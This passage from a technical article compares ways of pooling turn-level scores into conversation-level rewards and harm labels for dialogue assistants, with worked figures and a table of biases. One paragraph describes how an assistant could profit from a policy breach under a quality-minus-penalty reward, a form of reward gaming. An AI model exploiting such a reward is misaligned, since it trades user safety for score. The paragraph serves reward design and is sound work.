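| Soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 | 91.2 | 83.3 |

All prompts had five tokens, so the sum and the average are equivalent for them. The differences between rules on prompts were smaller than the variation between runs. For summaries, the average was best and the soft maximum worst, by more than the variation between runs. The paper's explanation is that a few keywords can make a good prompt but not a good summary.

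The formula suggests another explanation, that the comparison may be mainly between a bonus and a penalty for length. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 2, the highest possible reward gives a token only 1.65 times the credit of the lowest, so both soft rules spread credit almost as evenly as an average. Unlike an average, neither divides by the number of tokens. Doubling a text's length adds 1.39 to the soft maximum and subtracts 1.39 from the soft minimum, while changing the rewards alone can shift either by at most 1. The comparison also evaluates the trained model's text, not whether the token rewards were right.

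### Before using the scores as rewards

The final test requires conversations in which reviewers have judged every turn. With 200 flagged conversations, a developer can measure how often the highest-scoring turn is harmful. If the rate is 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The developer should use the same sample to test the simple alternatives, such as a model trained on copied labels or a language model that judges each turn directly.

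Testing whether the model can pick the best of several complete outputs does not replace testing its scores for individual turns. Jia and colleagues tested their model and its competitors on choosing the best solution and on finding the first error, again in mathematics. SCAN, which estimates each step's score by completing the solution many times, was second best at choosing solutions, with an average accuracy of 54.2% against 55.2% for their own model, but it scored only 29.1 at finding the first error, compared with 40.2. PQM, which learns to rank steps, was much better than SCAN at finding errors (38.1) but worse at choosing solutions (52.0%).

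Policy training should also use the pooling rule that produced the turn scores. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* does this for the average. It generates several dialogues from the same starting point and scores each by its mean turn reward. It then subtracts the mean of these dialogue scores from every turn's reward and divides by their standard deviation. If the group's mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.1, a dialogue with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets +3 for each good turn and −4 for the bad one. These values average 1.25, which is the dialogue's advantage over the group, so extra turns don't increase it by themselves.

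An average is less suitable for harm, because good replies can offset a breach. If a developer combines the quality score qₜ and the breach score pₜ into a turn reward of qₜ − c × pₜ, the assistant gains from a breach whenever it raises the quality scores of that turn and later ones by more than c in total. The developer must either make the penalty c large enough to prevent this or set a separate limit on harm.

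### Choices, biases and symptoms

The table matches each kind of label with a pooling function. The last two columns describe what happens to the turn scores if the function's assumption is wrong and where a developer would notice.

| Conversation label | Assumption | Pooling function | Bias if the assumption is wrong | Visible symptom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, where one breach is enough | Standard | Maximum, or softmax at a low temperature | If minor faults add up, one of them gets all the blame | Reviewers rarely flag conversations with a single fault |
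| Harmful, in short chats with unrelated risks | Standard, with independent doubts | Noisy-OR with a leak | If turns share a doubt, their scores are too low | The prediction rises with harmless padding, and no turn scores above 0.5 |
| Harmful only in combination | Presence-based | Product of one maximum per ingredient | If one turn is enough, the model misses it | Reviewers flag conversations that contain only one ingredient |
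| Share of faulty replies | Collective | Mean | If one breach decides, harmless turns beside it score too high | Apologies and refusals score as harmful, and padding lowers the prediction |
| Overall helpfulness, as a rating or preference | Collective | Mean | If the worst turn counts extra, good turns beside it score too low | The fitted exponent is well below 1 |
| Total number or cost of faults | Additive | Sum | If raters judge the average, scores absorb their view of length | The prediction follows the number of turns |
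| Whether the user got the right result | The final state decides | Last prefix score | If earlier turns matter too, their faults go unnoticed | Scores stay flat until the last turn |
| Rating in which some kinds of turn matter more | Weighted collective | Attention with one weight per kind of turn | If the weights are wrong, they hide wrong turn scores | Harmless conversations contain turns with high harm scores and almost no weight |
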